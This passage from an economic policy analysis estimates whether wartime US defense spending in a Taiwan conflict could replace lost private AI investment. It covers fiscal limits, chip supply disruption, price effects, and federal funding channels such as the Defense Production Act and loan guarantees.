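The larger effect would be on the rest of the economy. During the Korean War, the nondefense economy grew by about a quarter in current dollars, faster than prices, so Americans could rearm and still live better. After a 6.6 percent fall in GDP, a Korea-sized rise in defense spending would leave about $27.3 trillion for all other purposes, 15 percent less than the $32.2 trillion before the war. That is close to the 14 percent fall in nonmilitary output that Higgs calculated for 1941 to 1943. A Korea-sized budget in a Taiwan war could therefore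 reduce the output left for civilians about as much as World War II did, at least at first.

Part of that squeeze is the drop in AI investment, which would happen anyway. A slump caused by a chip shortage would also leave car and electronics workers idle, and some of them could work in shipyards or build data centers. In that respect, the wartime economy might resemble that of 1940 more than the fully employed economy of 2026.

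### Room to borrow

The federal government would begin a war in 2027 with more debt, higher interest costs and a larger deficit than it had before either of the earlier wars. The 2026 figures below are CBO projections from February.

| Share of GDP | 1940 | 1950 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public | 44% | roughly 80% | 101% |
| Net interest | 0.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Deficit | 3.0% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

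The Supreme Court has since struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and by August CBO had raised its fiscal 2026 deficit projection from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026). A $2.1 trillion deficit is about 6.6 percent of GDP. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* points out that the projections show large deficits even with the economy near full employment, when the government is normally best able to save.

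In 1950 the government spent about a third as much on interest as on defense. It now spends more on interest ($1,039 billion in fiscal 2026) than on defense ($885 billion in outlays). The House Budget Committee (2026) notes that, on current projections, interest will be almost double defense spending by 2036. Debt would by then be 120 percent of GDP, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946.

Higher taxes could not cover a Korea-sized rise in defense spending the way Truman's did. Federal receipts are about 17.5 percent of GDP, and adding 8.9 points would bring them to more than 26 percent. They peaked at 20.5 percent in 1944, according to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables*. Even abolishing everything Congress funds through annual appropriations outside defense, from highways to medical research, would save only $981 billion in 2027, a third of the amount needed. The recession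 would meanwhile cost the Treasury perhaps $370 billion a year if receipts fell only in proportion to GDP.

So most of the money would have to come from borrowing, and there is some reason to think the government could borrow that much. If it borrowed to fund an entire Korea-sized rise in defense spending, on top of the deficit CBO projects for 2027, the total deficit would be 14.6 percent of GDP. The deficit reached 14.7 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, and investors bought the bonds.

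But they bought them when interest rates were close to zero, and the emergency was short. If defense spending followed the Korean path, exceeding its prewar level by 2.3 points of GDP in the first year, 8.0 in the second and 8.9 in the third, borrowing for all of it would add 19 points to the debt. In an economy 6.6 percent smaller, debt would reach about 130 percent of GDP, before counting ordinary deficits. Interest on the new debt would cost around $210 billion a year at the government's current average rate, which is affordable. The greater danger is a rise in rates on the rest of the debt, because each additional percentage point would eventually cost about $340 billion a year, nearly half of what the four companies invest.

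A determined government could manage that risk as it did in the 1940s, by having the Federal Reserve hold interest rates down and either accepting the inflation or suppressing it with price controls. Debt would do more to limit how long a very large budget could last than to stop Congress from passing one. It would also make every large program harder to justify, including the replacement of private AI investment, which would be one of the largest.

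### Who else would want the money

Weapons come first on almost every list. The United States could run out of some long-range and precision-guided munitions in less than a week of fighting over the Taiwan Strait, according to CSIS research cited in *Top AI defense CEO sees China planning for a 'very protracted conflict'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In the same article, Tara Murphy Dougherty, who runs the defense software company Govini, says that replacing the munitions would take "much, much too long" and that half the fleet is in a depot or at a dock. Dougherty sells software to the Pentagon and has reason to stress its problems, but nine months of missile shortages in the Iran war support her warning about munitions.

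Ships would be the other large expense. Gompert and colleagues expected American losses by 2025 to range from significant to heavy, and recommended more submarines and other vessels that could survive Chinese missiles. The White House wants $65.8 billion for 34 ships in fiscal 2027, which doesn't include replacing any lost in a war. Missile defense, drones, critical minerals and military pay also have their own advocates and budget lines.

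How much this competition matters depends on the size of the increase. Doubling the shipbuilding request would take 15 percent of an increase like the one requested for 2027, but only 2 percent of one the size of the Korean War increase. Personnel, operations and maintenance would take much more. The Department of Defense spends about $550 billion a year on them, and the Korean War more than doubled the share of the labor force working for the department. Doubling those accounts would take 19 percent of an increase the size of the Korean War's, and nearly all of one the size of the increase after 2001.

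With a Korea-sized rise in defense spending, the government could triple every part of the present defense budget, at a cost of $2.1 trillion, and still have about $840 billion left, enough to replace all of the four companies' capital spending in 2026.

But a defense budget would grow to $3 trillion because the armed forces asked for particular things and persuaded Congress to pay for them, so no money would be left for AI unless somebody had already made the case for it. The break-even share is therefore only a measure of scale. In practice, an AI program would probably come on top of the military's requests, with its own effect on taxes and debt.

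### The first year

The break-even shares for past wars use the full size of each buildup, which took three to nine years to reach. Private investment could collapse within weeks, so the table converts the first three fiscal years of each buildup. The comparison is reasonably fair because each buildup began within weeks of a shock: the fall of France, the invasion of South Korea and the attacks of September 11.

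| Year of buildup | After 2001 ($ billions above prewar level) | Korean War | World War II |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 770 | 1,270 |
| Second | 230 | 2,660 | 5,230 |
| Third | 300 | 2,960 | 11,460 |

Replacing $730 billion would take 95 percent of the additional outlays in the first year of a Korea-sized buildup and 27 percent by the second.

Even a generous AI program would therefore not replace the lost private investment at first. Suppose a war removed half of the four companies' investment, $365 billion a year, and the government gave AI 15 percent of a Korea-sized rise, more than the break-even share of 12 percent. In the first year AI would get $115 billion, about $250 billion too little. It would get $400 billion in the second year and $445 billion in the third, slightly more than the annual loss, but after three years total investment would still be $135 billion behind. Companies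 would also have lost a year of research and revenue from the servers they could not buy in the first year, which later funding would not restore.

The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from the law, and it pays out money only after committing it. The committee blames the use of one-time money, which the Pentagon commits more slowly than regular appropriations. A wartime AI program would very likely begin with one-time money too.

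The pandemic shows that the government can move faster when the task is simple. Federal outlays rose from 21.0 percent of GDP in fiscal 2019 to 30.8 percent in fiscal 2020, a larger increase in one year than the Korean War brought in three. Most of the increase was money for households and businesses, which officials could send without waiting for anyone to build anything. Within weeks, a wartime government could similarly take over server orders or lend to companies whose bond sales had failed.

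### Would leaders put AI first?

If the wartime increase were divided like the existing budget, AI would get very little. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, or 1.3 percent of national defense spending. The same share of a Korea-sized increase would be less than $40 billion, about 5 percent of what the four companies invest. The 2027 request gives technology a much larger share, with $103 billion for next-generation technology and autonomy, or 23 percent of the requested increase. That share of a Korea-sized increase would be $680 billion. Most of the $103 billion is for drones and other hardware, but it shows that a technology program can receive about that large a share, at least in a request.

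Leaders who already believe that AI decides wars would have several reasons to protect investment in it. In its budget, the White House speaks of keeping American "dominance in AI" and includes money for new AI infrastructure, so the idea of public spending on data centers is not new. Gompert and colleagues expected economic and political strength to matter more than the opening battles in deciding a long war, and investment that produces results in the second or third year makes sense in such a war. AI might also make scarce forces go further. Gary Steele, who runs the drone software company Shield AI, predicts that cheaper weapons led by software will replace many of today's elaborate ones, though his company would profit if they did.

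The government also has a financial motive to support AI, separate from the war. The largest technology companies make up more than 30 percent of the S&P 500, according to Bloomberg Economics. If their investment plans collapsed, officials might step in to stop a market crash, as they have rescued banks, and support AI as a side effect.

The first argument on the other side is that new data centers would open too late to help. One that opens in 18 months is no use to a commander who may run out of missiles in a week. If the war lasted only a few months, it would end before most new construction had begun. Meanwhile, leaders would hear daily from the Navy and from allies under attack, and they could point to a shortage of interceptors that the public understood.

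The Senate Appropriations Committee also showed its priorities when it added $92 billion to the administration's discretionary request for 2027, mainly for munitions, drones, air and missile defense, new weapons, nuclear forces, ships, readiness and alliances. It did not list AI among the main purposes, though some of the weapons surely use it.

Voters would also demand federal money. A 6.6 percent fall in GDP would be a severe recession, and Congress responded to the 2020 recession by raising spending on benefits and relief from 13 percent of GDP to 22 percent. Legislators facing mass layoffs in the car industry would find it hard to justify giving several hundred billion dollars to some of the world's richest companies first.

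The arguments against funding AI seem stronger for roughly the first six months, and the arguments for it grow stronger the longer a war or rearmament lasts. AI would have the best chance of getting money meant for a long rivalry, which made up at least half of the Korean War increase in defense spending. In the meantime, leaders could also use measures that cost the budget little, such as loan guarantees or priority access to scarce equipment, and keep the cash for missiles.

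### How likely each increase is

A World War II-sized rise in defense spending is not a serious possibility. In an economy that had shrunk by 6.6 percent, it would leave about 40 percent less for everything except defense. The United States managed such a rise in the 1940s, when it had millions of unemployed workers, little debt and an enemy it meant to conquer. Two nuclear powers would probably settle, or escalate to the point where budgets no longer mattered, long before they had fought at that level for four years.

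A rise like the one requested for 2027 would be easy to pass if China attacked American forces. Congress balked at the sum in 2026 because the Iran war was unpopular and Republicans disagreed about the deficit. An attack in the Pacific would remove most of the first objection and some of the second. A rise as large as the one after 2001 would also be easy to pass, and would bring defense to 5 percent of GDP, the level President Trump already asks of NATO allies. The post-2001 rise took nine years, but after an attack one of that size could take two. A short war or a blockade might bring a smaller rise than either. If the four companies' investment fell by half, replacing the lost half would take between 61 and 82 percent of the new defense money, which no defense secretary would accept.

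Defense spending could rise by 8.9 points of GDP, but only with a long war or a lasting fear of the next one, and a public willing to borrow or pay on a scale it has not faced since 1953. The smaller version of the Korean case, a rise of about 5 points or $1.7 trillion, is more plausible for a war lasting more than a year. It would still nearly triple military spending as a share of the economy. Replacing half of the four companies' 2026 spending would take 22 percent of that increase, and half of $1.1 trillion would take 33 percent. Those shares are large but not absurd, since the technology category in the 2027 request is already 23 percent of the increase. Replacing all of the companies' spending would take 44 percent at the 2026 level and 66 percent at $1.1 trillion, more than the armed forces would plausibly give up while still short of missiles.

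## What wartime money could buy, and through which channels

If Taiwan's chip plants closed, replacing lost private investment with public money would not replace the lost computing power. Much of the money would instead raise the price of the remaining chips. The government could still use it to finish buildings, add electricity, start new chip plants and keep lenders from pulling out. It has legal tools for all of these, but most of them have little funding.

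### How much of the spending depends on Taiwan

A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). About $27 billion of that buys computing equipment, and the other $14 billion pays for the site, the building and the power supply. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Furman assumes that close to 90 percent of the computers and 80 percent of the communications equipment are imported, compared with 10 percent of construction. At those rates, about $25 billion of the campus's cost goes to imports. Furman uses an import share of 75 percent for all data-center spending above its earlier trend and thinks trade data could support a higher one.

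Taiwan is central to making advanced chips, packaging them and assembling servers, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Packaging joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data fast enough to keep it in use. Most of that memory comes from SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A war over Taiwan that spared South Korea could therefore leave the world with memory but too few processors to attach it to.

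The most quoted figure for Taiwan's share of advanced chips is out of date. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, a RAND study, puts TSMC's share of contract production of chips with features smaller than 10 nanometers at 92 percent, citing a 2021 industry report. CFR, a foreign-policy think tank, says around 90 percent. Bloomberg Economics' more recent figure of 62 percent is better. The sources define "advanced" differently, which explains part of the gap, so it doesn't show that Taiwan lost 30 points of market share in five years. Taiwan's share of AI chips is probably well above 62 percent, because Nvidia, AMD and Google all rely mainly on TSMC.

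American chip production is still small. TSMC's first Arizona plant began volume production in late 2024. TSMC originally planned for it to process 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, which is less than 2 percent of the company's total capacity of about 17 million a year. The plant's share of advanced wafers is larger, since many of the 17 million hold older kinds of chip. TSMC has since raised its planned US investment to $165 billion, with three more chip plants and two packaging plants, according to a company announcement carried by TechPowerUp. The packaging plants may matter as much as the chip plants. In late 2025, wafers made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade of Taiwan could have stopped production of those chips too.

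Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but a buyer can't easily move its orders to them. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's in a shortage. Engineers design a chip around a particular factory's process, and moving it to another usually takes a year or more of redesign and testing. Before the AI boom, CSET thought that $23 billion of federal incentives would bring enough capacity to meet all American demand for advanced logic chips through about 2027.

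### How long replacement would take

Estimates range from 20 months to 15 years, and they don't all measure the same thing. The 20-month figure, for other firms to catch up with TSMC, comes from Sosis's *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*. It shouldn't carry much weight, because Sosis links to "this report" for it without naming an author or describing a method, and it could refer to matching TSMC's technology, which is a very different task from matching its output.

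A 2021 US government review estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries, the plants that make chips to other companies' designs, would take three years and cost $350 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2021). That timeline is close to the three to five years new chip plants typically take to build, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The money would be the easier part. $350 billion is less than half of what the four largest companies are investing in 2026, and about 12 percent of one year's spending from a Korea-sized defense increase. Both numbers are probably too low now, since TSMC's Arizona project alone costs nearly half as much. According to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023), replacing Taiwan's chips would be nearly impossible even over several years.

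The two longest estimates come from *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 ChinaTalk interview. Eric Breckenfeld, then director of technology policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, said that building new plants would take a few years at best. Their staff would then have to learn to achieve a high yield, meaning a high proportion of working chips, without the engineers who know how TSMC does it. He said that would leave the world "a decade behind, at least." The 15-year estimate that Sosis also cites appears in the interview's introduction with no calculation, only a remark that the capital cost would run into the trillions.

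The gap between the three-year and ten-year estimates depends mostly on whether the engineers could leave Taiwan. Hassan Khan, the other guest, expected some of them to take their skills to plants elsewhere after a delay. Helping them leave with visas, transport and guaranteed jobs might be the cheapest useful thing a wartime government could do for chip production, but it would have to happen early. Three to five years is a reasonable guess for replacing part of the supply, starting with plants already under construction, and replacing all of it would take longer. The shortage caused by a war that began in 2027 would therefore probably outlast the war.

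The shortage would hit China too, because it also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power. Sosis thinks the United States might keep a good part of its lead, with the Arizona plants and Intel still making chips and chip sales to China cut off. A government that cared mainly about staying ahead of China might then accept a large absolute loss of computing power and spend the money on missiles.

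### How higher prices absorb the money

Suppose public and private buyers together keep spending $377 billion a year on AI equipment, roughly the amount for 2026, while part of the supply disappears. Prices then rise until the remaining equipment costs $377 billion in total. If supply falls by half, the average price doubles, and half the spending goes to the price increase. In general, the fraction of spending that goes to higher prices equals the fraction of supply lost.

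| Supply lost | Price compared with before | Equipment bought, at old prices ($ billions) | Absorbed by higher prices ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 283 | 94 |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 188.5 | 188.5 |
| 62% | 2.6 times | 143 | 234 |

Adding public money makes this worse. If supply had halved and the government added $150 billion, buyers would be spending $527 billion on the same equipment, which would have cost $188.5 billion at the old prices. Prices would be 2.8 times the old level, and the total number of servers would not increase. The government would get some of them, but only by outbidding the companies it wanted to help.

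The example is too simple. Long-term contracts fix some prices, some buyers would drop out instead of paying double, and chipmakers outside Taiwan would produce slightly more. Their extra profits would also help pay for new plants, so not all of the money would be wasted. The government could instead cap prices and ration chips, as it did with steel and aluminum in World War II. If supply halves, a cap at the old price would save $188.5 billion and deliver the same number of servers, but it would remove much of the reward for expanding. A sensible compromise would cap the price of existing output and pay more for output from new plants.

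Prices have already risen in 2026, even with every plant in Taiwan running. In April, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company would invest roughly $190 billion in the calendar year, including about $25 billion from higher component prices (Microsoft 2026). The same purchases would otherwise have cost about $165 billion, so the price increases added about 15 percent. Servers and other short-lived assets made up two-thirds of Microsoft's spending that quarter. If that share held all year and the whole increase fell on those assets, they would cost about 25 percent more than they would have without it.

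An accounting change for leases cut Microsoft's forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion in July without reducing what the company planned to build, CFO Dive reports. Microsoft's later figures are therefore not a sign that prices came down.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that prices have climbed for direct inputs to data centers, such as memory chips. By May the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent during the year, according to Epoch AI, even though supply was growing quickly. If demand alone can raise prices that much, a sudden loss of supply would raise them much more.

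### What money can still speed up

The quickest gains would come from AI chips that have been sold but are not yet running. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. That would leave between 4 million and 8 million in warehouses, in transit or waiting for a building and power. In a war, spending to finish the right data centers could raise working capacity by a quarter or more without new chip deliveries, though some of those chips would be outside the United States. Installation can also go faster. Microsoft said in April that, in its biggest regions, it had cut the time between a chip's arrival and its first use by nearly 20 percent since January.

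Owners could also keep old servers running. Hood listed replacing servers at the end of their lives among the uses competing for Microsoft's incoming supply. Postponing those replacements could let the new chips add capacity instead. Microsoft also got 40 percent more output from the same equipment for its most-used Copilot models through engineering work on hardware and software. A country short of chips would have good reason to pay for more of this work, although each round of improvements is likely to be harder than the last. Pooling the leading labs' chips would add a one-time gain worth roughly a year of growth.

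Buildings take longer but depend less on imports, and builders may have spare capacity. Construction spending on nonresidential projects other than data centers and power fell 13 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22 percent, according to Furman. Some of the crews who worked on such projects could build data centers or chip plants, though electricians and transformers would be harder to find.

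Power is probably a safer investment than data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power, transmission and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better chips and models. If servers didn't arrive, factories and households could still use the electricity, while an unequipped data center would sit empty. A wartime program should therefore finish only as many buildings as it can fill with chips already delivered or reliably on the way, and spend the rest of its construction money on power and chip plants. The chip plants would contribute little until the third year at the earliest, so they make sense mainly for a government that expects a long rivalry.

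### The channels open to the government

The government could pay for these things in at least five ways. Each already has a basis in law, but only some could operate at the necessary scale without a new vote in Congress.

| Channel | Legal basis | Funding limit | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | Appropriations acts and procurement law | Whatever Congress has appropriated for the purpose | Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion |
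| Advance orders | Defense Production Act, Title III | The act's own fund, including $1 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law | Ten-year price floor for the rare-earth producer MP Materials, 2025 |
| Loans and guarantees | Section 149 of Title 10, for the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital | Up to $200 billion of lending, with $1 billion to cover expected losses | $620 million loan for the magnet maker Vulcan Elements, 2025 |
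| Grants and equity stakes | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | $39 billion for chip manufacturing, mostly awarded by early 2025 | $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of Intel, 2025 |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | None for the order itself, but the buyer pays for the goods | Supplies for Covid-19 vaccines, 2020–21 |

**Direct purchase** is the simplest channel. The government could take over orders that companies could no longer pay for, and either own the servers or lease them back. Congress would have to appropriate the full price, and in a shortage this channel would raise prices the most. The government's own purchases of AI chips have been modest so far. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, as a partnership in which Nvidia and Oracle would share the investment.

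**Advance orders** let the government take on the risk that demand will disappear. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for its main rare-earth product for ten years. The government pays the difference only when the market price is lower. The Pentagon also promised that a new magnet plant would have buyers for everything it made.

A similar promise to a chipmaker could cost the government little, because AI companies would probably buy the chips first, much as manufacturers bought most of the machine tools that the Defense Plant Corporation had ordered in World War II. The present fund is much too small for this, since a single advanced chip plant costs more than $10 billion. Commitments above $50 million for any one shortage also require 30 days' notice to Congress, though the president can waive that rule in a national emergency.

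**Loans and guarantees** could finance the most investment with the least public money. The Office of Strategic Capital, which the Pentagon set up in 2022, can lend for chip manufacturing and packaging. It can lend up to $200 billion, but the 2025 law reserves half for critical minerals and related industries and half for producing low-cost weapons, and data centers fit poorly under either heading. If the office lent the full amount, the $1 billion provided for losses would cover half a cent per dollar, enough for few borrowers except very safe ones. The Energy Department has a separate lending program that suits power plants better. In November 2025 it lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years.

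**Grants and equity stakes** put money into companies that can't safely borrow more. The CHIPS Act gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans for its Arizona plants. A separate tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025, is available for chip plants of any size, but only if construction starts by the end of 2026. Congress would have to extend that deadline for the credit to cover plants started during a war in 2027.

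In August 2025, the government took shares in Intel at $20.47 each in exchange for $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Intel got the cash sooner and with fewer conditions, and taxpayers got a share of any profit. Critics questioned whether the CHIPS Act, which has no explicit provision for buying stock, allowed this. A stake also gives the government an interest in one chipmaker's success when it may need to deal fairly with several. Government equity in Amazon or Microsoft would make sense only in a severe financial crisis, because in peacetime both companies have plenty of cash and easy access to investors.

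**Priority orders** cost the least and would probably matter most in the first weeks. The Pentagon already uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put hundreds of thousands of its orders a year ahead of civilian ones, mostly for routine military supplies. A wartime administration could use the same power to send generators, transformers and American-made chips to chosen data centers. It would have to show that the work served the national defense, which would be easier for a military AI system than for a chatbot. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

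The power applies only within the United States, so officials can't use it to compel a plant in Taiwan or South Korea to ship anything, although the United States has voluntary supply agreements with some allies, including South Korea. Officials also might not know which orders to favor. In RAND's exercise for *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, players representing the government generally lacked information about what a loss of chips would mean for the country. A register of who holds which chips, and where, would cost almost nothing to prepare before a war.

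### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

A public argument in November 2025 showed how unpopular federal support for AI companies could be in peacetime. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure over eight years, while its annual revenue was around $20 billion. On November 5 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to finance its chips. She used the word "backstop" and said a federal guarantee would lower borrowing costs and let the company borrow more against each chip. Lenders are wary of chips as collateral because nobody knows how long the chips will hold their value.

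David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied the next day: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He pointed out that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. The administration preferred to help by making permits and power easier to get. Other critics objected that taxpayers would bear the losses while private investors kept the profits, and that a guarantee for OpenAI would disadvantage its rivals.

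Friar withdrew the remark within hours and wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He did defend loan guarantees for American chip plants, which OpenAI had discussed with the government, and the idea of the government building and owning computing capacity itself, provided that the public also benefited. But in late October, OpenAI had sent the White House a letter requesting broader support than Altman's statement suggested. The company asked for the chip-plant tax credit to cover AI data centers and servers as well, and for grants, loans or guarantees for makers of equipment such as transformers.

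Sacks had the better argument about peacetime. If investors won't lend to one company while they lend freely to its competitors, they have probably judged that company's risk correctly. A war would change this because lenders could cut off sound and unsound borrowers at once, leaving no healthy rival to take over the work. The objection about favoring one company would still apply, but a wartime program could answer most of it by charging a fee and offering the same terms to any borrower who passed a published test.

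### What a guarantee would cost

A loan guarantee costs the budget less than its face value because the government pays only when a borrower defaults. Since the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, the budget has recorded a guarantee's expected lifetime cost when the government makes the guarantee.

Suppose that technology companies want to sell $100 billion of bonds to pay for data centers, and that a war has frightened buyers away. The government guarantees the bonds. Its analysts expect a tenth of the borrowing, $10 billion, to end in default. After a default the government can sell the data center and recover 60 percent of the debt, so it expects to lose $4 billion. It charges a fee of 1 percent, or $1 billion. Ignoring interest, the expected cost is

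$100 billion × 10% × 40% − $1 billion = $3 billion.

A $3 billion appropriation therefore keeps $100 billion of investment going. Buying the same data centers outright would take $100 billion in appropriations, though the government would then own them. If capital markets closed in 2026, the four largest companies would have to replace the funding for at most a fifth of their spending, or $146 billion, as long as their sales held up. Guaranteeing that much at 3 cents on the dollar would cost about $4.4 billion, less than 1 percent of the extra defense spending in the first year of a Korea-sized buildup. These companies are much safer borrowers than the example assumes. At the same 3 cents, the $1 billion that the Office of Strategic Capital has for losses would support only about $33 billion, far below its $200 billion ceiling.

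The 3-cent cost depends on defaults staying rare, and AI borrowers would tend to default together. If demand for AI collapsed, 40 percent of the borrowing might default. With many data centers for sale at once and their chips aging, the government might recover only 30 percent of what it was owed. It would lose $27 billion after the fee, nine times what Congress had budgeted, and the law would let the Treasury pay the difference without another vote. Covering only 80 percent of each loss would limit this and give lenders a reason to vet borrowers.

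The cost per dollar of extra investment also rises if some of the bonds would have sold without help. If investors would have bought two-thirds of them anyway, the $3 billion would have produced only $33 billion of extra investment, at 9 cents per dollar, which is still much cheaper than a grant.

Loan guarantees help only when a lack of money is holding a project back. For a few billion dollars, they could keep construction crews, power projects and chip plants going through a financial panic. But a company that can't get servers has no reason to borrow for them, even with a guarantee.
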